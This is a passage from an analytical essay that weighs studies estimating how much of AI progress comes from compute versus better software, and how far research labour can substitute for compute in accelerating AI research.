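Two series that both rise for decades will look closely related even if neither affects the other. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in compute. The share of variation explained by compute fell from 88% to 3% for chess, from 49% to 24% for Go, from 85% to 18% for oil and from 94% to 37% for three-day forecasts. Longer forecasts showed no statistically significant relationship. The share stayed high for protein folding, but there were only four changes to compare. They point out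 that the test is demanding, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

Their better argument comes from experiments. Before buying a bigger computer, the US weather agency, NOAA, can let a forecast that has to be ready in one hour run for two and see whether it improves. Thompson told MIT News that forecasts also improved abruptly when the agency installed new machines. These are good reasons to believe that compute helps. An abrupt improvement is more informative than a smooth trend, but it overstates the effect of compute if the agency introduced better software along with the machine.

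### Adding the date

In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues started from a formula like Hoffmann's and multiplied the number of weights and the amount of training text by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. In the resulting formula, a newer model behaves like a larger one trained on more text. This method doesn't require choosing a particular score, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that it needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

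"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested 231 models on three standard collections of text and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), a software gain of almost 3 times a year. A later calculation with updated data, which Ho reports in his Epoch AI essay, kept the central estimate but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

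They also compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Versions in which the value of scale differed between designs or changed over time did almost as well as the one they chose. Their data therefore couldn't show whether software gains depended on scale, as the training experiments suggest they do.

### If some laboratories have better software

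This study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objected that developers may choose how much compute to use based partly on the quality of their algorithms, which the data don't fully record.

Suppose that in the earlier example the true values are *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.02, so software hardly improves. But in any given year, the laboratories with a tenth of the compute have software that is 1.9 times as efficient, perhaps because they had to be careful with compute. Their models then trail the larger ones by 1.15 points instead of 1.61. An analyst who assumes that all laboratories have equally good software in a given year will estimate *a* at 0.5, which is too low, and attribute the rest of the trend to software becoming 1.8 times as efficient each year. If the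 laboratories with the most compute have the best software instead, the analyst will underestimate software progress.

In his Epoch AI essay, Ho accepts that software efficiency could be growing as much as nine times more slowly than he estimated in 2024, and calls the objection potentially devastating. If the factor of nine applies to growth on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and software efficiency would grow only about 12% a year.

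### The Rosetta Stone estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues partly avoided both problems. They estimated the value of compute only from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so software quality was the same within each family.

The capability score they used comes from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 tests. It assumes that

score on a test = *σ*(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

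where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place all the models and all the tests on one scale, even though no model took every test. The equation includes neither compute nor dates. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year.

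They then fitted

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

to three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average value of *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed, they calculated *b*, the quality of the software, for every other model, and found that it had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly software gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times. Their range is 1 to 50 times, which Ho later gives as 2 to 50.

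Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*.

| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly software gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 0.22 | 2.7 times (1.1–6.5) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) |

As in the two-case example, the less compute helps, the more of the trend must come from software. The figure for all models together is probably too low, since bigger models also tended to be newer and to have better software. Fitting compute and date in one step gives a factor of 20 a year instead, with a range of 7 to 40. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effects of compute and software this way.

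Their main estimate, that software contributed 0.3 of the yearly 0.55 points, also implies that software's share of the progress was roughly half, or a little more. But their range of 0.1 to 0.5 points allows a share anywhere from about 20% to 90%. These figures also rest on the assumption that compute was worth as much to every other developer as it was to Meta.

Developers might also have inflated the scores by tuning their models for well-known tests. To check, the researchers compared capability on tests whose results developers advertise with capability on other tests. The difference was 0.12 points, or less than three months of progress at the frontier, and could easily have been due to chance.

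### From 1.1 to 300 times a year

Across the studies in Ho's Epoch AI essay, estimates of software progress, including their error ranges, run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, software accounts for 6% of the growth in effective compute at the low end and 80% at the high end.

Ho still thinks that software probably becomes several times as efficient each year, because different methods all allow for rapid progress, which he doubts is a coincidence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies use many of the same models and the same guesses about secret training runs, so they may share errors. None fully covers post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

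### Separating developers from the field

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally good. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their equation has four parts:

log-odds of the score = compute effect + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

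The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. The period effect is progress shared by the whole field, the developer effect is one company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to one model.

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Shared progress from the first period (up to September 2023) to the last (from July 2024) had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Even within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

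Differences this large support Whitfill's objection, because models from the same month clearly don't have equally good software. In the study, developers of smaller models also appeared more efficient, which would make earlier estimates of software progress too high, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the developer effect may come from compute that the study didn't count. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute from each model's own size and training text. If a larger model wrote some of that text, their figure leaves out the compute used to write it. This could matter for Microsoft's small Phi models, which Millidge cites as an example of what synthetic data can do.

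The 7.5-fold shared gain is less certain than it looks, because all of it came between the first period and the middle one, and it depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The last column of this table shows the study's other results, converted with its own formula.

| Sample | Log-odds gained from ten times the compute | Shared software gain, first to last period |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 7.5 times |
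| 122 models from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2 times (not significant) |
| The smaller 61 of these | 1.10 | 1.7 times (not significant) |
| The larger 61 of these | 0.47 | 51 times |

Again, estimated software progress is high where the estimated value of compute is low. Adding developer effects controls for lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't solve the basic problem that compute and software improved together.

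The study attributes most of the improvement in the best models to compute. It compares Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3. The change in the remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's. Mertens and colleagues also attributed 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale.

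OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate that they call very uncertain. The fall in the remainder could mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient or that the estimate is too high. When they left out all models whose compute came from this source, scale was still the largest contributor at the frontier.

Software mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after correcting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

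### Which results survive

The most reliable finding is that the compute needed to repeat an old result has fallen. If a model matches an earlier one with a fiftieth of the compute, something other than its own training compute has improved, however much compute helps in general. The size of the fall is less certain, and some of it may come from compute used on larger models that helped to train the smaller one.

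The large role of compute at the frontier also holds up fairly well for 2023 to early 2025. Even with the lowest value of compute in the MIT study, 0.47 instead of 0.79, growth in compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5-point gain in log-odds. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is also ten times too high, that falls to 1.3, still about half the gain. But the study left out ten reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through each answer. Mertens and colleagues report that including them makes frontier progress depend less on scale, though scale remains the largest factor.

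The yearly rates of software progress, and the percentage shares based on them, aren't precise. They can still be good enough to forecast performance while compute keeps growing at its usual pace, since both cases in the example predict a rise of 1.0 a year. If training compute stopped growing, the forecast would be 0.3 a year in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Even 0.3 could be too high, because records of finished models leave out the research compute that developers used to find better methods.

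## Estimating how far researchers can replace compute

Economists use a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output, to estimate how far researchers can make up for missing compute. Here the inputs are research labour and research compute, and the output is software progress.

### A formula with a ceiling

Davidson's note for Forethought uses the formula

*Y* = [½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*),

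where *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The two halves are weights, and they mean that 1% more of either input would at first speed progress up by 0.5%. The number *ρ* (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). Economists call the formula CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", because the elasticity is the same whatever the mix of inputs.

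If *ρ* = −0.2, the elasticity is 0.83. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, *L*^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches (½)^−5 = 32. Even an infinite number of researchers could therefore make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *K*^½ × *L*^½, known as Cobb-Douglas, and *Y* can grow without limit as researchers are added.

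| Research labour, with compute fixed | Pace if *ρ* = −0.4 (elasticity 0.71) | Pace if *ρ* = −0.2 (elasticity 0.83) | Pace if *ρ* = 0 (elasticity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | no limit |

The three cases are hard to tell apart with ten times the staff, but they differ by a factor of almost 200 with a million times the staff.

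The ceiling is quite sensitive to the weights, although Davidson says they matter less than *ρ*. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, about its share of research spending at OpenAI, the ceiling for *ρ* = −0.2 is (⅔)^−5, or 7.6 times today's pace instead of 32.

The value of −0.4 comes from Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. Davidson thinks *ρ* for AI research is more likely to lie between −0.2 and 0, partly because most estimates cover only the first year or so after a change. Over longer periods, firms adapt how they work to their new mix of inputs, and the elasticity is closer to 1. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise this way in days or weeks.

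He also points out that the factory estimates measure the effect of having more workers, but not of having better ones. In a survey he mentions, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was 6 times as fast. A laboratory also has other ways to improve its models if large experiments become the bottleneck. It can put its extra labour into designing better small experiments, or into the software that surrounds a finished model.

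Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. This informed opinion is hard to check because nobody has seen a laboratory with even a hundred times the usual labour per chip.

### What AI companies bought as compute got cheaper

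Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed factory numbers with an estimate from AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their method assumes that a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company shifts towards compute, and the size of the shift gives the elasticity *σ* (sigma):

log(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × log(wage / price of compute) + constant.

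If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of a calculation, the company's response depends on *σ*. If *σ* is 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per employee and splits its budget between salaries and compute as before. If *σ* is 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If *σ* is 0.5, it uses only about three times as much, and salaries take a larger share.

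The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where available and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the cost of renting the chips that each company probably had that year.

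The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. As computation became much cheaper, the companies increased their compute per employee by a larger proportion than prices changed.

The other version of the model gives nearly the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments on models close in size to the company's best, so the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than calculations got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could do little without these experiments. The estimate of *σ* is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve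 nothing without extra experiments.

The weakest part of the study is its figure for research compute. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. An error in the ratio does not affect the estimate of 2.58 if it is the same for every company and year, because it only changes the constant. But if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, the estimate would be off.

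The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the version with near-frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which is a strange assumption in a study of how companies adjust that number. The ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Once the regression adjusts for training compute, research compute is fixed and only headcount varies. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that companies with a given amount of training compute didn't employ fewer people when labour became relatively expensive, but it provides very little evidence about experiments.

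Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong for a related reason. They also give some evidence for it. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimated effect of prices, but it did. However, they had calculated research compute from training compute, so adding it would probably have changed the estimate even if raw compute were the right input.

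The estimate of 2.58 isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The paper describes the second result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. The standard error of that result is about 0.1, so it is also consistent with a value of exactly 1.

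### Cheaper chips or a drift towards compute?

Better records would remove some of these problems, but not the main one, which is that very different elasticities can fit the same data. Suppose that wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and that compute per researcher rises a hundredfold. An elasticity of 2 would explain this, but so would an elasticity of 0.5 combined with a change in methods. In the second case, the change in relative prices would account for about a threefold rise. The remaining rise of about 32-fold would have happened even at constant prices, because researchers moved to methods, such as deep learning, that need more calculations per person.

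If prices and methods both change steadily, every elasticity fits the record equally well with the right drift. It was similarly hard to separate the value of compute from the passage of time in the last section's regressions on published models. The two estimates from AI companies look much like the two possible explanations, price changes and drift. In the equation for near-frontier experiments, the growing size of models acts as the drift, and it accounts for so much of the rise in compute per employee that nothing is left for prices to explain.

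Economists have known about this problem for decades. Oberfield and Raval credit *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) with proving that researchers can't determine the elasticity solely from records of output, inputs and the value of an additional unit of each input, however long the records are. They also need prices that moved for reasons unrelated to the drift.

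Other economists are more optimistic about estimating both the elasticity and the drift. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulated data to work out when this is possible. It requires further assumptions. If the drift is steady, for example, researchers can estimate the elasticity from how prices move around their trend. That assumption is hard to defend for AI research, where methods changed abruptly around 2012 and again when developers adopted large language models.

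There are three more reasons why trends are a poor guide here.

1. Companies buy chips and hire people at the same time. When a laboratory raises money, it usually does both within a year or two, so there are few cases where one input grew while the other stood still.

2. Both inputs respond to promising ideas. If a laboratory discovers that a new method works, investors give it more money, and it buys chips and hires researchers to develop the method. Its software then improves quickly. Part of that improvement would have come from the idea with the old staff and machines, but a regression credits all of it to the new ones.

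3. Company records leave out other people's research. The Transformer relies on shortcuts between layers, known as residual connections, that became popular through work on image recognition. A study of language-model companies would count the benefit of that work but not the people and machines that produced it.

Whitfill and Wu tried to address the second problem by using only the part of the wage data that follows local wages for skilled workers, which a single AI company can hardly influence. The results barely changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But local wages also rise over time, so this approach can't separate the effect of prices from a gradual change in methods over the same period. An AI boom may also push up skilled wages in a city like San Francisco, where several AI companies compete for the same people.

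### Comparing papers from the same year

A drift over time matters less in a comparison of projects from the same year. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson made such comparisons in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, using 136 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. Each model either named the object in a photograph or found several objects in it. They measured each model's improvement over the earlier models that researchers were then using for comparison.

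They also needed to measure each team's skill, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records. Partway through, the network compressed all its information about the authors into a single number, which they used as the team's "human capital". This number predicts citations much better than the authors' earlier citation counts do, but it has no natural unit, and citations are only a rough sign of good research.

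A team with 1% more compute made about 0.15 to 0.18% more progress, and a team with 1% more human capital made about 0.28 to 0.30% more. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a company should spend between 29% and 44% of its research budget on compute, depending on the version of their model. Equipment accounts for less than 20% of research budgets in most American science and engineering.

They also tested whether the value of compute depends on the skill of the team, and estimated an elasticity of substitution very close to 1. That would mean no hard ceiling on what labour could achieve, but the returns would be modest. By their estimates, increasing human capital a thousandfold with the same compute would make progress about 7 times as fast.

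These numbers are hard to apply to the search for better software. The compute figures cover the training of the published model, not the experiments that led to it. If a team takes an existing design, trains a larger version and gets a better score, the study counts that as progress, even though nobody has found a better method. The study mostly shows how far a clever team can make up for a small training run, not how many experiments it can do without.

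The estimation method also favours the elasticity that Besiroglu and colleagues found, because they fitted a simplified form of the CES formula that is accurate only when the elasticity is close to 1. The estimate would also be biased if teams with promising ideas got more compute, or if skilled researchers joined laboratories with large machines, and comparing papers from the same year wouldn't remove that bias.

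### What a sudden change in chip supply would add

An unexpected change in chip supply could provide the price change that Diamond and colleagues' result requires. Suppose the chip-factory fire in the earlier example doubles the price one group of laboratories pays for compute, instead of halving the group's compute, and leaves the other group's price unchanged. Over the next year, compute per researcher grows by 50% in the spared group and 5% in the exposed one. The exposed laboratories then have 0.7 times as much compute per researcher as they would have had without the fire. Because their price doubled, the elasticity is log 0.7 / log 0.5, or about 0.5. Any drift towards compute-intensive methods cancels out if both groups share it.

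Export controls don't fit this design well, because they ration chips instead of raising their price. A study of rationing would have to measure the effect on software progress itself, and that effect would have to be large to reveal much about substitution. With equal weights and a fixed staff, halving research compute slows progress by 29% if the elasticity is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5. No measure of software progress is good enough to distinguish these. Cutting compute a hundredfold would leave progress at 10% of its former pace if the elasticity is 1 and at 2% if it is 0.5, a difference that even a poor measure might detect.

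A small shock can still show roughly how much a little more or less compute matters, which is what the weights in the formula describe. To find the elasticity, researchers would have to compare shocks of very different sizes, or compare how the same shock affects laboratories with many researchers per chip and those with few.

Anyone using a loss of chips to estimate how far researchers can replace compute would also have to wait for laboratories to adapt. In the first months, a laboratory still has the experiments it planned for a larger machine, and it may take a year or two to learn how to work with fewer chips. An early estimate would therefore make compute look harder to replace than it is in the long run. In a later estimate, the effect of losing chips would be harder to separate from the effects of everything else that had happened in the meantime.

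### Eight orders of magnitude

The compute available for AI research has already changed far more than in any hardware shock. In a reply to Davidson's note, one critic estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, or 100 million times, in the 13 years since AlexNet, while research labour at the frontier had grown by three or perhaps four. The critic argued that if labour and compute were poor substitutes, one of them would have become a crippling bottleneck in that time.

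The CES formula shows how strong this argument is. The calculation assumes that both inputs matter equally today and that labour has grown a thousandfold since 2012, so compute per researcher was 100,000 times lower then. An unlimited number of extra researchers in 2012 would have made software progress only 2.5% faster with the factory value of *ρ* = −0.4, and 61% faster with *ρ* = −0.2. The 2.5% figure is very hard to believe, and it conflicts with Karpathy's memory that around 2011 the field seemed short of algorithms, not computers.

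A low elasticity also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has grown.

Davidson found this a convincing argument against the simple formula, and said it moved him further towards values of *ρ* above −0.2. But he thought it was weaker against a version in which the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. If such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a laboratory whose total compute and largest training run both grow tenfold can do no more of them than before. Davidson guessed that this input had shrunk a little, rather than grown by eight orders of magnitude. He estimated that labour had grown only about tenfold, after allowing for less skilled recruits and duplicated work. With *ρ* = −0.4, labour's weight would then have fallen from a half to about 28%, so extra researchers would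 still be useful. This version also explains why companies spend more and more on compute, since they need it just to keep the number of experiments steady.

Davidson had already argued against this version in his note for Forethought. If near-frontier experiments were essential, he wrote, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Another reader objected that each leading company might have kept running as many of these experiments by buying more machines. Davidson replied tentatively that in 2015 even the largest runs took far less than a tenth of a laboratory's compute, but that this was no longer true. Denain and Wu's figure of 9.6% for OpenAI's final runs in 2024 gives his reply little support, because it suggests that a leading laboratory still had plenty of compute for large experiments.

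The critic also asked Davidson to imagine a company with OpenAI's machines whose staff thought at a tenth of the speed and were no better than OpenAI's median researcher. The critic argued that this company would surely make much slower progress, and that it would be an odd coincidence if faster and better thinking stopped helping at exactly the level human researchers have reached. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments, but he did not find it decisive. He replied that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more, which suggests that compute already limits them.

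Both sides assume that the formula stayed the same from 2012 to 2025, but it may have changed. Researchers in 2012 used methods that suited their machines, and they may have made good progress with little compute because the improvements of that time were easy to test on small networks. If today's improvements are harder to test that way, the elasticity could be low now even though compute never became a severe bottleneck. The 13 years of history can't rule out this kind of drift any better than the company records could.

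### The return to research effort

Even if we knew the elasticity, we would also need to know how much software progress a given amount of research brings. Ideas tend to get harder to find, so research effort usually has to grow for software to keep improving at the same rate. The return to research is

*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

If *r* is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of the software, compared with what it would otherwise have been.

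Rough figures for OpenAI cover the period after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its compute grew 3.7-fold each year and its staff 2.3-fold, which are logarithmic growth rates of 1.3 and 0.85. Compute took about 67% of research spending and people about 33%, so research effort grew at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year. If software became 3 times as efficient each year, its growth rate was 1.1, and the return to research effort was 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

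A return of 1 is the threshold above which automated research could keep accelerating. Suppose AI systems do all the research. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, which doubles research effort. Each round then brings a bigger gain than the last if doubling the effort more than doubles software efficiency, and a smaller gain if it less than doubles it.

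But the figure of 0.96 applies when labour and compute grow together. If research compute is fixed and the elasticity is 1, only labour's third of the effort can grow, and the return falls to about 0.32. An elasticity below 1 lowers the return further, because labour's share of the effort shrinks as labour becomes more abundant.

The return might recover to 0.96 if better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs, since a laboratory could then run more experiments on the same chips. The saving disappears if experiments have to keep up with the best models rather than stay at the same level of capability. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for final training runs by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

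Each step in this calculation rests on an assumption that could be wrong.

- Using spending shares as weights assumes that the company divides its budget well. If it buys too many chips for the researchers it has, the calculation overstates the importance of compute. Reasonable estimates of compute's share run from 59% to 75%, which changes the return with fixed compute to anything from 0.40 to 0.23.
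- Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that software has improved at a steady pace. If progress has recently sped up, the ratio mixes the effects of old and new research.
- Using OpenAI's own inputs assumes that the company's software progress came from its own research. Inputs at universities probably grew more slowly, so including them would reduce the growth of research effort and raise the return.
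- The assumed rate of software progress matters most of all. With Ho's newer guess of 10 times a year, the return is 2.0, or 0.66 with fixed compute. Across his range of 2 to 50 times a year, it runs from 0.6 to 3.4, or from 0.2 to 1.1 with fixed compute.

On the same figures, with an elasticity of 1, OpenAI's software would eventually improve about 2-fold a year instead of 3-fold if its compute grew half as fast while its staff kept growing as before. If its research compute stopped growing, the rate would fall to about 1.3-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast for AI agents is more pessimistic because it treats compute as the only limit. On that assumption, halving the growth of compute would reduce software progress to 1.7-fold a year.

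### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues used this approach to calculate their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which is a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used rounder numbers, with software and research effort both growing 3-fold a year, which gives a return of exactly 1. They estimated from past models that the index rises by about 6.5 points when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient, so each point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

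Their estimate of the actual effect starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies then couldn't show that AI made engineers more productive. By Claude Opus 4.8, the index had risen 16 points, and Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey that AI made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

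At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to research that adds another 0.56 of a point, which leads to a further 0.3, and so on. The feedback makes progress faster, but each round adds less than the one before.

The true figure for the period is probably well below 9%. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Research output also rises less than people's productivity, because research needs compute too. If labour is a third of research effort and the elasticity is 1, making everyone 4 times as productive raises output only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

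But the average since early 2025 may understate the present effect. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If those systems do useful work, research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, which also undermines the return of 1 used in the calculation. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to these systems.

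The calculation holds outside inputs fixed, but better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller model that they haven't yet estimated. The loop could keep progress accelerating even if labour replaces compute poorly, but only as fast as companies can build data centres and find the money and electricity to run them. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%.
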